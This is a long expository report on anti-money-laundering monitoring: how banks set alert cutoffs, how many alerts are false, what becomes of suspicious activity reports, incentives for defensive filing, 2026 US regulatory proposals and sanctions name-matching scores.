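If the same investigators review cases above and below the cutoff, and are equally strict with both, their results can show whether the share of reportable cases is lower below it, even if they get the shares themselves wrong. A bank can also give some cases to two investigators who work separately. If they often disagree, a count of six productive cases in 300 could as easily have been three or ten. Agreement is weaker evidence about the count's reliability, because both may have learned the same habits in the same training.

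Automating the review can entrench those habits. Deloitte describes a model that learns from how long investigators spend on each alert, on the theory that those closed quickly and routinely are probably harmless. The model may save a lot of work, but investigators can also close an alert quickly because they have a backlog or don't recognize a laundering method, and the model would learn to suppress those alerts too. It would also learn only from events that became alerts, and this bias would grow as the bank suppressed more alerts.

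### What US regulators ask for now

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7 in April 2011, and it was the main US text on checking bank models for 15 years. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2, replaced it on April 17, 2026, though many compliance guides still cite SR 11-7. The new guidance also replaced a 2021 statement on how SR 11-7 applied to anti-money-laundering systems. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued SR 26-2 jointly with the Federal Reserve, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the OCC was also withdrawing its own handbook on the subject.

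The new guidance may not cover a simple scenario. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates, and it excludes deterministic rules with no such theory behind their design or use. A rule that alerts at $9,000 because a manager thought the figure sensible seems to fall outside that definition. Coverage is less clear if the bank chose $9,000 from a percentile and used a statistical method to form its segments.

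The agencies recommend that banks validate systems that do count as models, including those bought from vendors, normally before first use. Validators should examine whether the design makes sense and compare the model's output with real outcomes. Banks should then keep monitoring the model as their customers and products change. The agencies also look for "effective challenge," meaning critical review by experts who are independent enough to object and influential enough to get changes made.

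The agencies suggest checking the expert judgment built into a model by comparing the model's output with outcomes. In money-laundering monitoring, however, the outcomes are usually expert judgments too, about whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR).

The guidance is not binding. The agencies say they will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they may act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It does not cover generative or agentic AI. In November 2026 the OCC issued a framework for examiners who review banks' use of AI. Newsroom America describes it as a resource that sets no new expectations for banks.

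A bank still has to test rules that fall outside the guidance on models. Most US financial institutions must include independent testing in their anti-money-laundering programs. Under FFIEC's manual, banks should also test cutoffs periodically and have systems independently validated, whether or not a system counts as a model. Examiners also judge the quality of the bank's own tests. Under OCC (2025) procedures, they may rely on an audit of the bank's cash reports but reject its audit of suspicious activity monitoring if that audit covered too little.

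Examiners can look directly for suspicious activity that a bank's system missed. Under FFIEC's examination procedures, they select customer accounts based on risk, read two to three months of statements, and check whether the system detected anything they found unusual. If it did not, they look for the cause, such as a badly chosen filter. Because this test starts from accounts rather than alerts, it can uncover laundering that falls far below any cutoff or that no scenario covers. But the accounts are not chosen at random, so the findings don't give a miss rate for the whole bank. The procedures also warn against tailoring the number of alerts solely to existing staff.

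In April 2026, FinCEN proposed focusing supervision and enforcement against banks on significant or systemic failures. The Federal Reserve issued a matching proposal in July, and Morrison Foerster still described the agencies' rules as proposals in late October. If the rules take effect, missing one customer should have less serious consequences for a bank, and the bank will have more reason to show that its testing as a whole works.

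## How many alerts are false, and has better scoring changed that?

Banks, consultancies and software companies often claim that at least 95% of money-laundering alerts are false. One source of the figure is an opinion column, Thomson Reuters Regulatory Intelligence's *Anti-money laundering controls failing to detect terrorists, cartels, and sanctioned states* (2018). In it, Joshua Fruth wrote that first reviewers close over 95% of alerts as false positives and that about 98% of alerts never lead to a SAR. Fruth worked for a consultancy that advises banks on these controls, used the numbers to argue for a different method of detection, and gave no source for them. Google Cloud (2023) cited the column for both numbers when it launched a money-laundering detection product. McKinsey's *The investigator centered approach to financial crime* puts the share of false alerts at more than 90% for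 most banks.

Fruth's two figures measure different stages of review. Out of 100 alerts, about five would get past the first reviewer and two would end in a SAR, so three of the five full investigations would also find nothing to report. People sometimes apply stricter tests, counting an alert as false if no agency followed up the SAR or no court convicted anyone. But an alert can fail those tests and still have been worth raising, for example if a prosecutor drops a case for lack of evidence against a customer who really was laundering money.

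### What banks have reported

The best-known US numbers come from the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 member banks with assets from about $50 billion to over $500 billion. In 2017 the banks reviewed approximately 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 SARs, or about one SAR for every 25 alerts. If each SAR came from a single alert, 96% of alerts led to no report, which is close to Fruth's 98%. The true share could be somewhat lower, because one SAR can cover several alerts, or somewhat higher, because some SARs begin with an employee's tip.

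The survey contains another 4% figure, which is often misquoted. Among the surveyed banks that record when law enforcement contacts them about a SAR, the median share of SARs that led to an inquiry was 4%. American Banker's *Is there a better way to fight money laundering* reported this as agencies following up on only 4% of all the SARs, and the Bank Policy Institute has since described it in much the same way.

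An inquiry to the bank is also a poor measure of whether anyone used the report, because agencies can search FinCEN's database without telling the bank. According to the IRS, review teams in 94 federal judicial districts meet regularly to pick out SARs worth pursuing. The American Bankers Association, another trade group, complains that a bank typically "hears nothing more" after it files.

The Bank Policy Institute has an interest in the result, because its members would save money if they had fewer alerts to review. In *Exemptions to Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2021), a letter to US regulators, it calls itself a "public policy, research and advocacy group." It considers the current rules outdated and carried out the survey to support changing them. The 19 banks employed over 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion on the work. That would be $150 per alert if all of it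 went on alerts, but it also paid for other duties such as reporting cash transactions. This is no reason to doubt the counts of alerts and SARs, but using inquiries as the test of usefulness favors the institute's case.

European figures suggest that the share of alerts that are false varies between banks. The consultancy EY (2018) interviewed banks in late 2017, mostly about their European operations, and asked what happened to their alerts. The columns show averages for four kinds of business; "markets" means trading in securities and similar products.

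| What happened to the alert | Retail | Corporate | Wealth | Markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed at first review | 75.7% | 69.0% | 84.7% | 84.6% |
| Caused by a data error | 1.1% | 15.0% | 0.3% | 9.0% |
| Investigated further, then closed | 9.1% | 10.0% | 14.0% | 6.2% |
| Led to a SAR | 14.0% | 6.0% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

First reviewers closed fewer than 95% of alerts in all four, even counting data errors as closed. One in seven retail alerts led to a SAR, compared with one in 500 in markets, where banks commonly went a year without a SAR from their monitoring system. EY seems to have had only about 20 participants, judging by its percentages, so each column may describe just a few banks.

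Some false alerts have little to do with the cutoff. In corporate banking, more than twice as many alerts came from data errors as led to SARs. A bank could prevent the alerts caused by errors by correcting its records, without missing any more laundering. EY also found that the average share of alerts leading to SARs had barely changed since its 2014 survey, although banks had spent heavily on their systems in between. First review still made up two thirds of investigators' work.

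These figures don't apply to card fraud, where precision depends heavily on the fraud rate and, as Wu's test showed, on whether the bank ranks payments by score alone or by score and amount.

At the other extreme, the Bank Policy Institute found a median true-match rate of 0.00004% in sanctions screening, or one in 2.5 million, and some banks had no true customer matches. The rate appears to cover everything the banks screened, including names that raised no alert, so the share of alerts that were true matches would be higher.

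### What becomes of the reports

Counting SARs as successes makes sense only if SARs are useful, and the US government publishes some evidence on that. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million SARs from all types of firms and more than 63.9 million searches of FinCEN's data. About 2.5 million of the searches went through FinCEN's own search tool, and the rest came from federal partners with a direct connection to the data. The search count doesn't show how many searches found anything.

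The figures from the IRS's criminal investigators are more informative. In 88.6% of the cases they opened in fiscal 2025, the main subject already appeared in at least one report under the Bank Secrecy Act. But only 11.7% of their investigations began with such a report. The gap is wide partly because the act also requires reports of large cash transactions, which can cover any business that handles a lot of cash. In about two thirds of the new cases, the main subject appeared in a cash report.

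FinCEN also reports that the share of active FBI investigations linked to SARs or cash reports ranges from 15.1% in international terrorism to 47.6% in a program against organized drug crime. A link doesn't show that the report helped, and sometimes the investigation may have led to the report, since banks often review a customer after a law enforcement inquiry.

FinCEN's most favorable numbers come from a survey of about 1,400 people who use its search tool. Of those who query the data, 91% find it valuable for detecting and deterring illicit activity, and 86% of respondents said it had been used to open a new investigation or examination. Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, objects that FinCEN presents this as "Effectiveness +90%" when it only measures satisfaction. The objection is sound, because users can be satisfied with a database in which most reports are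 never useful. Anthony, who writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that wants to end the Bank Secrecy Act, also points out that agencies have every reason to value data they get free. FinCEN warns that the response rate was below 80% and that nobody checked how nonrespondents might differ.

Anthony's own headline figure also has problems. It starts from an estimated 2,631 IRS criminal investigations in 2025. About 308 of these (11.7%) began with a report of any kind, and 275 of the 308 (89.3%) began with a SAR. Anthony compares the 275 with all 28.7 million reports, most of which are cash reports that banks must file whether or not they suspect anything. If only SARs are counted, there was one such IRS investigation for about every 17,500 SARs. Even this ratio understates the value of SARs, because it leaves out other agencies' investigations and any investigation that a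 SAR helped after it had started.

German data also cover what prosecutors decided. Germany's financial intelligence unit, which has a role similar to FinCEN's, received 374,693 suspicious activity reports in 2025. PayTechLaw's *FIU Annual Report 2025*, a law blog's analysis, notes that prosecutors sent back 41,743 notices about how cases had ended. About 96% of the notices were for discontinued cases, and only 1,669 were for indictments, judgments or similar court decisions. The unit cautions that a report can still have helped even if the case was discontinued, since investigators often use the information to pursue the crime that produced the money.

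The unit also passed 67,024 analysis reports to other authorities that year, equal to 18% of the number of incoming reports. FIU Deutschland's previous annual report, *Jahresbericht 2024*, explains that one analysis can combine several suspicious activity reports, so the share of incoming reports that reached an investigator could be much higher.

So the industry's measure leaves out uses that banks never hear about, and FinCEN's measures include uses that may have made no difference. The usual substitute is banks' own decisions about whether to file a SAR, but banks tend to file when in doubt because the law gives them reasons to.

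### Moving the cutoff or improving the model

A bank can always reduce its false alerts by raising the cutoff, without improving its model. In the earlier example, a higher cutoff shrank the queue from 5,080 alerts to about 1,060, but the system caught 60 frauds instead of 80.

Each cutoff gives one pair of recall and precision values, and plotting all the pairs for a model produces a curve. Changing the cutoff moves the bank along that curve. A better model has a different curve, with higher precision at the same recall. If a new model caught 80 frauds with only 1,060 alerts, the bank would have the shorter queue without missing the extra 20 frauds.

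A claim of "60% fewer false positives" could describe either change. Telling them apart requires holding one quantity fixed, for instance by letting both models raise the same number of alerts and counting how many bad events each one finds.

Lawmakers can also trade some detection for fewer reports by raising the dollar limits for filing. FinCEN calculated for GAO that doubling the limits would have cut the number of suspicious activity reports banks filed in 2018 by 21% and the number of cash reports by 65%. That would save work, but it would not make anyone better at recognizing laundering.

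### HSBC's results

The most prominent claim that better scoring can catch more crime with fewer alerts comes from HSBC, which developed a monitoring system with Google and piloted it in 2021. The system replaces alerts from separate rules with one risk score per customer, based on transactions, links between customers and what the bank knows about the customer. Google Cloud announced that HSBC's alerts had fallen by more than 60% while the bank detected two to four times as much "true positive risk." HSBC's *Harnessing the power of AI to fight financial crime* instead reports 60% fewer false positive cases and two to four times more financial crime found.

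If both results are right, HSBC did more than raise its cutoff, because a higher cutoff on the same model can't find more crime. Suppose the old rules produced 1,000 alerts and 40 SARs, the average ratio in the US survey. With 60% fewer alerts and two to four times as many SARs, the new system would produce 80 to 160 SARs from 400 alerts. The share of alerts leading to a SAR would rise from 4% to between 20% and 40%. HSBC's actual ratio under the old rules may have been quite different.

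According to a footnote in Google Cloud's announcement, "two to four times" compares the number of SARs filed with the new system to the number filed in a similar period under the old rules. "More financial crime" therefore means that HSBC's staff filed more reports. Some of the increase could have causes other than better scoring. The amount of laundering may have differed between the two periods, and investigators with 60% fewer alerts have more time for each. The new system also gives them an explanation of why it flagged a customer, which may make a report easier to write.

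The numbers come from HSBC and from the company that sells the product. Neither has published how many customers the new model would have missed among those reported under the old rules. That figure matters because a bank could double its SARs by finding many more cases of a common type while missing a rarer, more serious type that the old rules caught. HSBC could check for this by running both systems on the same months of data and mixing their alerts, so that investigators don't know which system raised each one.

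The results seem to have lasted. In *How Google AI tech helped HSBC revolutionize its AML system*, O'Donogue quotes Nish Ranatunga, HSBC's head of financial crime risk models, who told a conference in 2025 that the bank was finding more than twice as many SARs as under the old rules and working four times faster. By then the model was HSBC's main detection system for transactional banking. A bank probably wouldn't keep relying on a model that performed worse than its rules, but HSBC's continued use of the model doesn't show how much better it is.

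### Project Hertha

Project Hertha, run by the Bank of England and a research arm of the Bank for International Settlements, made a fairer comparison using simulated data. It tested whether a payment system can help banks find laundering spread across several of them. A bank sees all the activity in its own customers' accounts but cannot follow money that moves to another bank. The payment system's operator can follow money between banks, but sees only the time, amount and purpose of each payment and coded identifiers for the two parties.

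The BIS Innovation Hub's *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems* describes the test, which used 1.8 million simulated accounts at eight artificial banks, with 308 million transactions over a year and 2,000 added laundering schemes of ten types. About 1% of accounts were illicit, and every system had to flag 1% of accounts, so none could look better merely by raising more or fewer alerts. The researchers trained the models on seven of the ten types and held back the other three to test how well the models detected new types of scheme.

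| Illicit accounts found | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks using payment system scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known types of scheme | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New types of scheme | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All types | 44% | 39% | 49% |

The headline improvements of 12% overall and 26% for new schemes are relative. The share of illicit accounts that banks found rose by five percentage points overall and by eight for new schemes. The systems flagged about as many accounts as were illicit, so precision was roughly equal to recall. Even with the extra scores, about half of the flagged accounts were innocent.

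The researchers also tried different cutoffs for the payment system's own model. Of the 500 highest-scoring accounts, 5% were false positives. When the model flagged enough accounts to catch 51% of the illicit ones, 73% of its flags were false. Changing the cutoff affected the share of false flags far more than adding the payment system's scores did, but each change that reduced false flags also left more illicit accounts undetected.

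Hertha's researchers knew exactly which accounts were illicit, an advantage no bank has. When they withheld this information and used a model that only detects unusual behavior, the payment system found 6% of illicit accounts instead of 39%, and 92% to 95% of the flags were false. A bank is somewhere in between, because it can train a model on past SARs but not on proven laundering. The schemes were also based on experts' ideas about how criminals behave, and the data included no business accounts. The BIS Innovation Hub calls the gain in detection material but small, and a similar tool would depend on banks continually reporting the results of their investigations.

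### AI that closes alerts

A bank can also keep its old detection system and use software to close some of the alerts. Ranatunga said HSBC started this way, by scoring the output of its rules to decide which results a person should investigate, and thought many banks were still at that stage. In late 2017, 74% of the participants in EY's survey had invested or planned to invest in software that scores or closes alerts.

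This arrangement can raise precision but not recall. The software receives only events the rules have already flagged, so it can't find a launderer the rules missed. If it wrongly dismisses an alert, it can also lose a launderer the bank would otherwise have caught. The bank gains recall only if it uses the saved time for other detection work, such as reviewing the extra alerts from lower rule cutoffs.

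With language models, such software can read news articles and company records as well as account data. Sayari (2026), which sells data for checking the identity of people and companies, reports that customers' systems had 70% fewer false positives and that the time to resolve an alert fell from 20 hours to under two minutes. Both figures measure work saved, but a bank would also need to know how many alerts the system closed that an investigator would have reported.

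Academic tests can measure errors directly, but often on easier cases. In *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance*, Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026) built an agent that searches the web for negative news about a person, reads the results and computes a risk score. They tested it on politicians and other prominent officials, people on regulators' watchlists and sanctioned people, with names from academic sources as the clean group. The system could separate high-risk from low-risk people, but a sanctioned person and a professor usually have very different press coverage. A bank's reviewer may face a harder case, such as deciding whether an article about a fraudster concerns the customer or someone else with the same name.

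Agreement with human reviewers can also be a misleading measure. If 4% of alerts lead to a SAR, a program that closed every alert without reading it would match the investigators' final outcome 96% of the time. The important measure is how many of the other 4% the software closes.

Karataev (2026) argues in *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks* that success now depends less on getting information faster than on recognizing when not to trust a machine's output. Banks can check the alerts that software closes with the same sampling they use below a cutoff. Suppose that software closes 7,000 of 10,000 alerts, and that 400 of the 10,000 deserve a SAR. Investigators review a random 300 of the closed alerts and find nothing reportable. At the 95% bound, the 7,000 could still include about 70 reportable cases, more than a sixth of the 400. To lower the bound to about 20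 cases, investigators would have to review roughly 1,000 closed alerts and again find nothing reportable, which would still save them about 6,000 reviews.

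## Why do banks alert and report more than seems useful?

A bank that reports an innocent customer usually loses little more than the cost of the paperwork. Regulators don't fine it for a mistaken report, and US law is meant to shield it from lawsuits by the customers it names. But regulators may fine a bank that fails to report a launderer. Filing is therefore safer when staff are unsure. A report that a bank files mainly to protect itself is called a defensive filing.

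Alerts can protect the bank too, because examiners judge mainly whether it followed its process. When a reviewer closes an alert with written reasons, the bank has a record that someone looked at the customer, which it wouldn't have if the transaction had never raised an alert. That record alone can justify a low cutoff, even if nearly all the extra alerts are for harmless transactions.

### The crying-wolf model

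The economist Előd Takáts studied where this incentive leads in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2006). He named the problem after the boy in the fable who raised so many false alarms that nobody came when the wolf did. His model has one bank, one government and one transfer of money, which may or may not be laundering.

The bank can pay to monitor the transfer. If it does, it receives a private signal, high or low, that is right more often than not. It then decides whether to report. The government can't see the signal, only whether the bank reported, and it uses that to decide how hard to investigate. If it uncovers laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank.

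Suppose, for example, that 1,000 of 100,000 transfers are laundering and that the signal is right 90% of the time. It is high for 900 of the laundering transfers and 9,900 of the innocent ones, so a transfer with a high signal has an 8.3% chance of being laundering. Of the 89,200 transfers with a low signal, 100 (0.11%) are laundering.

In Takáts's model, the government should investigate a transfer with a probability proportional to the chance that it is laundering. If the government investigates successfully 50% of the time after a high signal, it should do so only 0.67% of the time after a low one. It can follow this plan if the bank reports exactly the transfers with high signals, and it then uncovers about 45% of all laundering.

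The bank, however, is thinking about the fine. Let q be the chance that a transfer with a low signal is laundering, I the chance that the government investigates a transfer nobody reported, F the fine and c the cost of filing. The bank reports even a transfer with a low signal when

q × I × F > c, or F > c / (q × I).

If filing costs $100, this happens once the fine exceeds about $13.3 million. Above that level, the bank reports every transfer, and the government learns nothing from a report. It has to assume each transfer still has the original 1% chance of being laundering, so it investigates each one 6% of the time and uncovers only 6% of the laundering.

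A fine can also be too small to justify the cost of monitoring, and a bank that doesn't monitor has nothing to report. If monitoring costs $10 per transfer, the fine must be at least $344,000 to make the bank monitor and report the high signals.

| Fine | What the bank does | Laundering uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | doesn't monitor or report | 6% |
| $344,000 to $13.3 million | reports transfers with a high signal | 45% |
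| Above $13.3 million | reports every transfer | 6% |

An excessive fine is worse than no fine, because the government uncovers the same 6% while the bank spends $110 on every transfer. In the model, as the harm from laundering grows, the government investigates more transfers, including ones that nobody reported, so the bank is more likely to be caught for failing to report. If the government investigated unreported transfers twice as often, the bank would start reporting everything once the fine reached about $6.6 million. Takáts therefore concludes that fines on banks should fall as laundering becomes more harmful.

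The collapse depends on assuming that a report can't convey how suspicious the bank is. Real SARs include a written account of the facts, so an investigator can often tell a strong report from a weak one. Weak reports slow down an investigator who reads new filings as they arrive, but they do much less harm to one who searches the database for a name. Real reports are therefore unlikely to become as useless as those in the model, though banks still have an incentive to file too many.

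### Takáts's remedies

The simplest remedy is a smaller fine. Takáts also suggests a safe harbor, a period in which regulators promise not to fine banks that report well. A third proposal is to charge banks a fee for each report, because every extra report makes the others less informative and the bank that files it doesn't suffer that loss. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole, so the fee would discourage weak reports without making banks poorer on average.

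The fee matters most when filing is cheap. If software cut the cost of a report in the example from $100 to $1, the bank would monitor only if the fine were at least $167,000. But it would report everything at any fine above $133,000, so no fine would produce useful reports. A $99 fee per report would bring the cost back to $100 and restore the original range. Takáts warned in 2006 that new technology could cause this problem by making reports cheaper, and the warning is more relevant now that language models can draft reports.

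Takáts supported the model with US data. FinCEN's fines for failing to file rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The annual number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. But federal prosecutions for money laundering declined after peaking in 1999, although the available estimates suggested that the amount of laundering had hardly changed. In 2005, FinCEN complained that institutions increasingly saw more filing as "the key to avoiding regulatory and criminal scrutiny."

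These figures fit the model, but they cover one country over a few years in which much else changed. Prosecutions began to fall before the Patriot Act of 2001 tightened the rules and before FinCEN issued its first such fine. The count also includes only cases in which laundering was the most serious charge, so it leaves out cases in which a report helped convict someone of a more serious crime, such as drug dealing. FinCEN's complaint is better evidence that banks were filing defensively, but it doesn't show how much information was lost.

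### What happened after inspections in Italy

If pressure from regulators mainly produces defensive filing, the extra reports should be low quality. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, tested this with data on 736 Italian banks in 2012 and 2013. Regulators inspected 325 of the banks in those years, and 192 inspections led to action, from a letter of reprimand to a request for a fine.

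Inspected banks filed an average of 22 reports per quarter before their inspection and 40 afterwards. This increase is a misleading measure of the inspections' effect, because larger banks file more and may be inspected at different times, and reporting can also change across the whole industry. The researchers therefore used a difference-in-differences design. They compared the change in each inspected bank's reporting, from the quarter before the inspection to the quarter after it, with the change at uninspected banks over the same period. They gave more weight to uninspected banks that resembled the inspected ones in size, region and past reporting.

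By this measure, an inspection led to about 3.6 extra reports per quarter, an increase of 18%. Italy's financial intelligence unit rates each report for risk. The extra reports were split almost evenly between low and high ratings, and the share with high ratings didn't change significantly. The effect came mostly from inspections that led to action. Inspections without follow-up produced about one extra report, which could easily have been chance.

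After an inspection, the number of reports that banks themselves rated high-risk rose by 17%, while the number they rated low-risk rose by 7%. The intelligence unit saw no such shift toward more serious reports. Gara and colleagues suggest that the banks may have worked harder and sincerely believed they were finding riskier transactions, or may have wanted to look as if they were.

*Anti-money-laundering oversight and banks' reporting of suspicious transactions* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2024) added data on what investigators did with the reports. Reports that mattered to investigators also increased, and there was some evidence that banks had become better at screening as well as more willing to file.

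This is much better evidence than a national trend, but regulators didn't choose banks at random, and the method can't rule out that they picked banks whose reporting was about to change anyway. The researchers also worked for the two institutions that carried out the inspections, and one of those institutions rated the reports.

Even taken at face value, the result is consistent with Takáts's model, in which more pressure improves reporting as long as the bank was doing too little before. Italian banks seem to have been doing too little, and many of them received no more than a letter. The study shows that pressure can produce useful reports, but it doesn't show what happens to a bank that already files a lot and fears a fine of tens of millions.

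### Why the Netherlands looked different

The US system imposed fines of that size. *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) compares it with the much milder Dutch system. Both countries had moved from fixed reporting rules towards letting firms judge what was suspicious. In the US, reports from banks and similar institutions roughly quadrupled, from 163,000 in 2000 to 649,000 in 2007. In the Netherlands, reports from firms other than money transfer businesses halved, from 50,631 in 2005 to 25,093 in 2007.

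Fewer reports did not lead to fewer convictions. Dutch convictions for money laundering rose from 113 in 2004 to 427 in 2007, and the Netherlands convicted several times as many people per inhabitant each year as the US federal courts did. After checking the banks' 2007 reports against other data, the Dutch intelligence unit judged 48% of them suspicious.

The maximum Dutch fine for failing to report was €150,000, and most cases ended in a settlement of no more than €11,250. The contrast fits Takáts's model, but other changes could explain much of it. In 2005 the Netherlands raised the threshold for automatically reporting certain transactions from €10,000 to €15,000, which would have reduced reports even if nobody's judgment had changed. It had also made laundering a separate crime only in 2001, so convictions were likely to rise as prosecutors began to use the new law. Its intelligence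 unit could also combine reports with police, tax and social security records, which makes a weak report more useful.

Unger and van Waarden doubt that the US could simply copy the low Dutch fines. They attribute US banks' caution to the legal system as a whole, with its large penalties, frequent lawsuits and uncertain outcomes. Dutch regulators had traditionally preferred advice and negotiation.

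Low reporting in the Netherlands has not lasted either. DNB, the Dutch central bank, later wrote that the number of unusual transactions reported by banks "has risen sharply" as banks stepped up their efforts to comply. It also noted that its legal powers had expanded over the years. The low reporting in 2007 may therefore have reflected weak supervision as well as good judgment.

### Banks that gain from looking away

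In Takáts's model, a bank earns nothing extra from a criminal customer. Real banks do earn extra from such customers, so they may report too little. Gao, Pacelli and colleagues, in *Dirty Money*, argue that banks under pressure to make profits apply laxer reporting standards and that criminals seek out these banks.

A bank with laxer standards reports a smaller share of the suspicious activity it handles, but it also attracts more of that activity. If the second effect is larger, a lax bank files more reports than a strict one. A rising count of SARs could then indicate bad controls rather than excessive caution.

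US county data support this account. Counties where a few banks held most of the deposits, and so faced less competition, had fewer SARs per person. An increase of one standard deviation in concentration was associated with 11% to 16% fewer reports. Counties whose banks had higher profits or more capital also had fewer reports.

Crime could affect both the number of suspicious activity reports (SARs) in a county and its banks' profits, so the researchers looked for a change in bank finances unrelated to local crime. Shale gas production brought unexpected deposits to some banks. SAR filings then fell in counties in other states where those banks had branches. The link between profits and SARs also remained when the researchers accounted for local crime, using reports from casinos and money transfer businesses as a measure.

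Gao and colleagues tested defensive filing as an alternative explanation. They reasoned that if banks filed only to protect themselves, a high number of SARs would not predict later violations. They found that it did. This weakens the idea that all extra reports are defensive, but many still could be, because a bank that knows its controls are weak has both a higher risk of violations and a stronger reason to file defensively. The researchers also had to infer how strict each bank was, because nobody can observe the suspicious activity a bank doesn't report.

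### When caution wins and when profit wins

The two accounts fit together if the bank's decision includes what it would lose by reporting a customer. Call this v, the expected profit from the business that a report would drive away. The bank then reports when

q × I × F > c + v.

Here q is the chance that this customer is laundering money, whatever signal the bank has. In the earlier example, v was zero and the bank began to report everything once the fine reached $13.3 million. If reporting cost it another $900 in lost business, the fine would have to reach about $133 million before the bank reported everything.

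A bank is therefore likely to err on the side of reporting when the customer brings in little money, a report costs little to file and regulators have recently found and punished missed cases. It is more likely to put profit first when the customer is valuable and a missed case is unlikely to be discovered. The same bank might file reports on hundreds of small cash depositors and ask few questions about a wealthy client, a difference that its total number of reports wouldn't show.

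The quality of the reports would be better evidence of whether a bank is filing defensively. If a bank files more reports after a fine and the share that investigators find useful drops sharply, the extra reports are probably defensive. The bank has probably started to find cases it used to miss if that share holds steady, as it did in Italy. A bank that attracts criminals could also file many useful reports, so regulators would also need to check how much suspicious activity it failed to report. Examiners can do that by reading account statements, as described earlier, but it is slow.

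### What examiners can count

US banks blame examiners for much of the excess. Greg Baer of the Bank Policy Institute argued in testimony to Congress that examiners count what they can see. An examiner can see a late report, a missing document or an alert closed without a good explanation, but usually can't see whether a report helped to catch anyone. A bank that spends less time on routine alerts and more on a difficult investigation may therefore look worse in an examination, even if it helps the police more.

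Banks can review and report more than seems useful even when nobody threatens them. For example, the rules didn't require banks to keep repeating customer reviews after filing a suspicious activity report (SAR), but banks had reason to continue as long as they thought an examiner might object if they stopped.

Law enforcement agencies and anti-corruption groups reply that a report can be useful long after the bank files it, and that banks have a financial interest in doing less. The IRS figures described earlier give this reply some support, since the main subject of most new criminal cases already appeared in a report. But many of those reports were routine cash reports, and the figures describe the database as a whole. To decide whether banks should file less, regulators would need to know how often agencies use the reports that banks were least sure about. Regulators could find out by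 asking banks to mark the reports they considered borderline and checking some years later whether agencies had used any of them.

### The 2026 US proposals

On April 7, 2026, FinCEN proposed new rules for anti-money-laundering programs. The OCC, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the National Credit Union Administration published matching proposals the same day, and the Federal Reserve followed on July 7.

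The proposals would require banks to assess their own risks and give more attention and resources to higher-risk customers and activities. Most banks already do these assessments, but the current rules don't explicitly require them. According to Morrison Foerster, FinCEN also intends for banks to put less effort into lower-risk areas. A bank with thousands of low-value alerts would then have a reason to raise some cutoffs and use the time elsewhere.

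The rules would also separate a program's design from its operation. If a bank has designed its program properly, regulators could take major action over how the bank runs it only for "significant or systemic" failures, not for what the Federal Reserve's version calls "isolated, technical, or immaterial" ones. Regulators would have to consult FinCEN before taking certain actions. They could still act against a bank that never set up an adequate program, and the limits would not apply to criminal cases.

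A bad cutoff may be hard to place on either side of that line. A cutoff that was too high from the start looks like a design flaw, while one that the bank failed to update as its customers changed looks like an operational failure. A bank that raises its cutoffs would therefore still want to document its reasons and test what it misses.

The proposals reduce the penalty a bank should expect for missing one customer, which in Takáts's model weakens the case for defensive filing. *Fed proposal calls for higher threshold for BSA/AML citation* (Campbell, 2026) describes the same shift in emphasis from isolated shortcomings to systemic flaws. As Morrison Foerster describes them, the proposals don't include a charge for reports, so filing would remain the cheaper option in a doubtful case. Large penalties would also remain possible, and they may influence compliance officers more than the wording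 of a proposed rule. In August 2026, FinCEN fined a UBS brokerage firm $125 million for willful violations.

The proposals also try to make banks less afraid of new technology. A bank that experimented responsibly with machine learning or generative AI would face no added risk of major supervisory action solely for using it. This could help banks replace crude rules with better scoring, but could also lead to more reports if they mainly used AI to write them faster.

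None of these program rules was final as of late October 2026. The comment period on FinCEN's proposal ended on June 9, and FinCEN suggested giving firms 12 months to comply once it issues a final rule. On November 17, FinCEN published another proposal, covering how banks check their customers. FDIC (2026) welcomed that proposal because it would give banks more freedom to focus on the greatest threats.

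The main risk is that a bank may use its freedom to save money instead of moving staff to more serious cases. Gao and colleagues' findings suggest that banks with weak profits would be the most tempted. *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* (Appel, 2026) reported on December 3 that the US is falling short, according to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, and two other international bodies. Their conclusion concerns the US system in general, not the proposed rules, but it makes it harder to argue that US banks simply do too much.

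Italy is trying to improve reports more directly. Berghella (2026), in *Anti-money laundering*, describes new instructions from Italy's financial intelligence unit that aim for better, more complete and more timely reports and discourage automatic ones. A bank that follows them has to assess each alert before deciding whether to report it, which takes more of its investigators' time but should leave the authorities with fewer weak reports to read.

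## How are cutoffs set in sanctions screening, where one miss can break the law?

Liability for sanctions violations is strict, so a bank can follow its process perfectly and still owe a penalty if its software doesn't recognize a name.

### How a filter scores two names

An entry on a sanctions list gives a name, often with aliases, birth dates and nationalities. A bank's records may spell the same name differently. Arabic and Russian names have several common spellings in the Latin alphabet, and a man listed as Abd al-Rahman may be Abdurrahman in a Turkish bank's records. Customers also leave out middle names, and clerks make typing errors.

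Many filters therefore use a similarity score such as Jaro-Winkler. It counts the letters that two names share in roughly the same positions and adds credit for a shared beginning. If m letters match in names of length a and b, and t is half the number of matching letters that appear in a different order, then

J = (m/a + m/b + (m − t)/m) / 3

score = J + 0.1 × k × (1 − J),

where k is the number of identical letters at the start, up to four.

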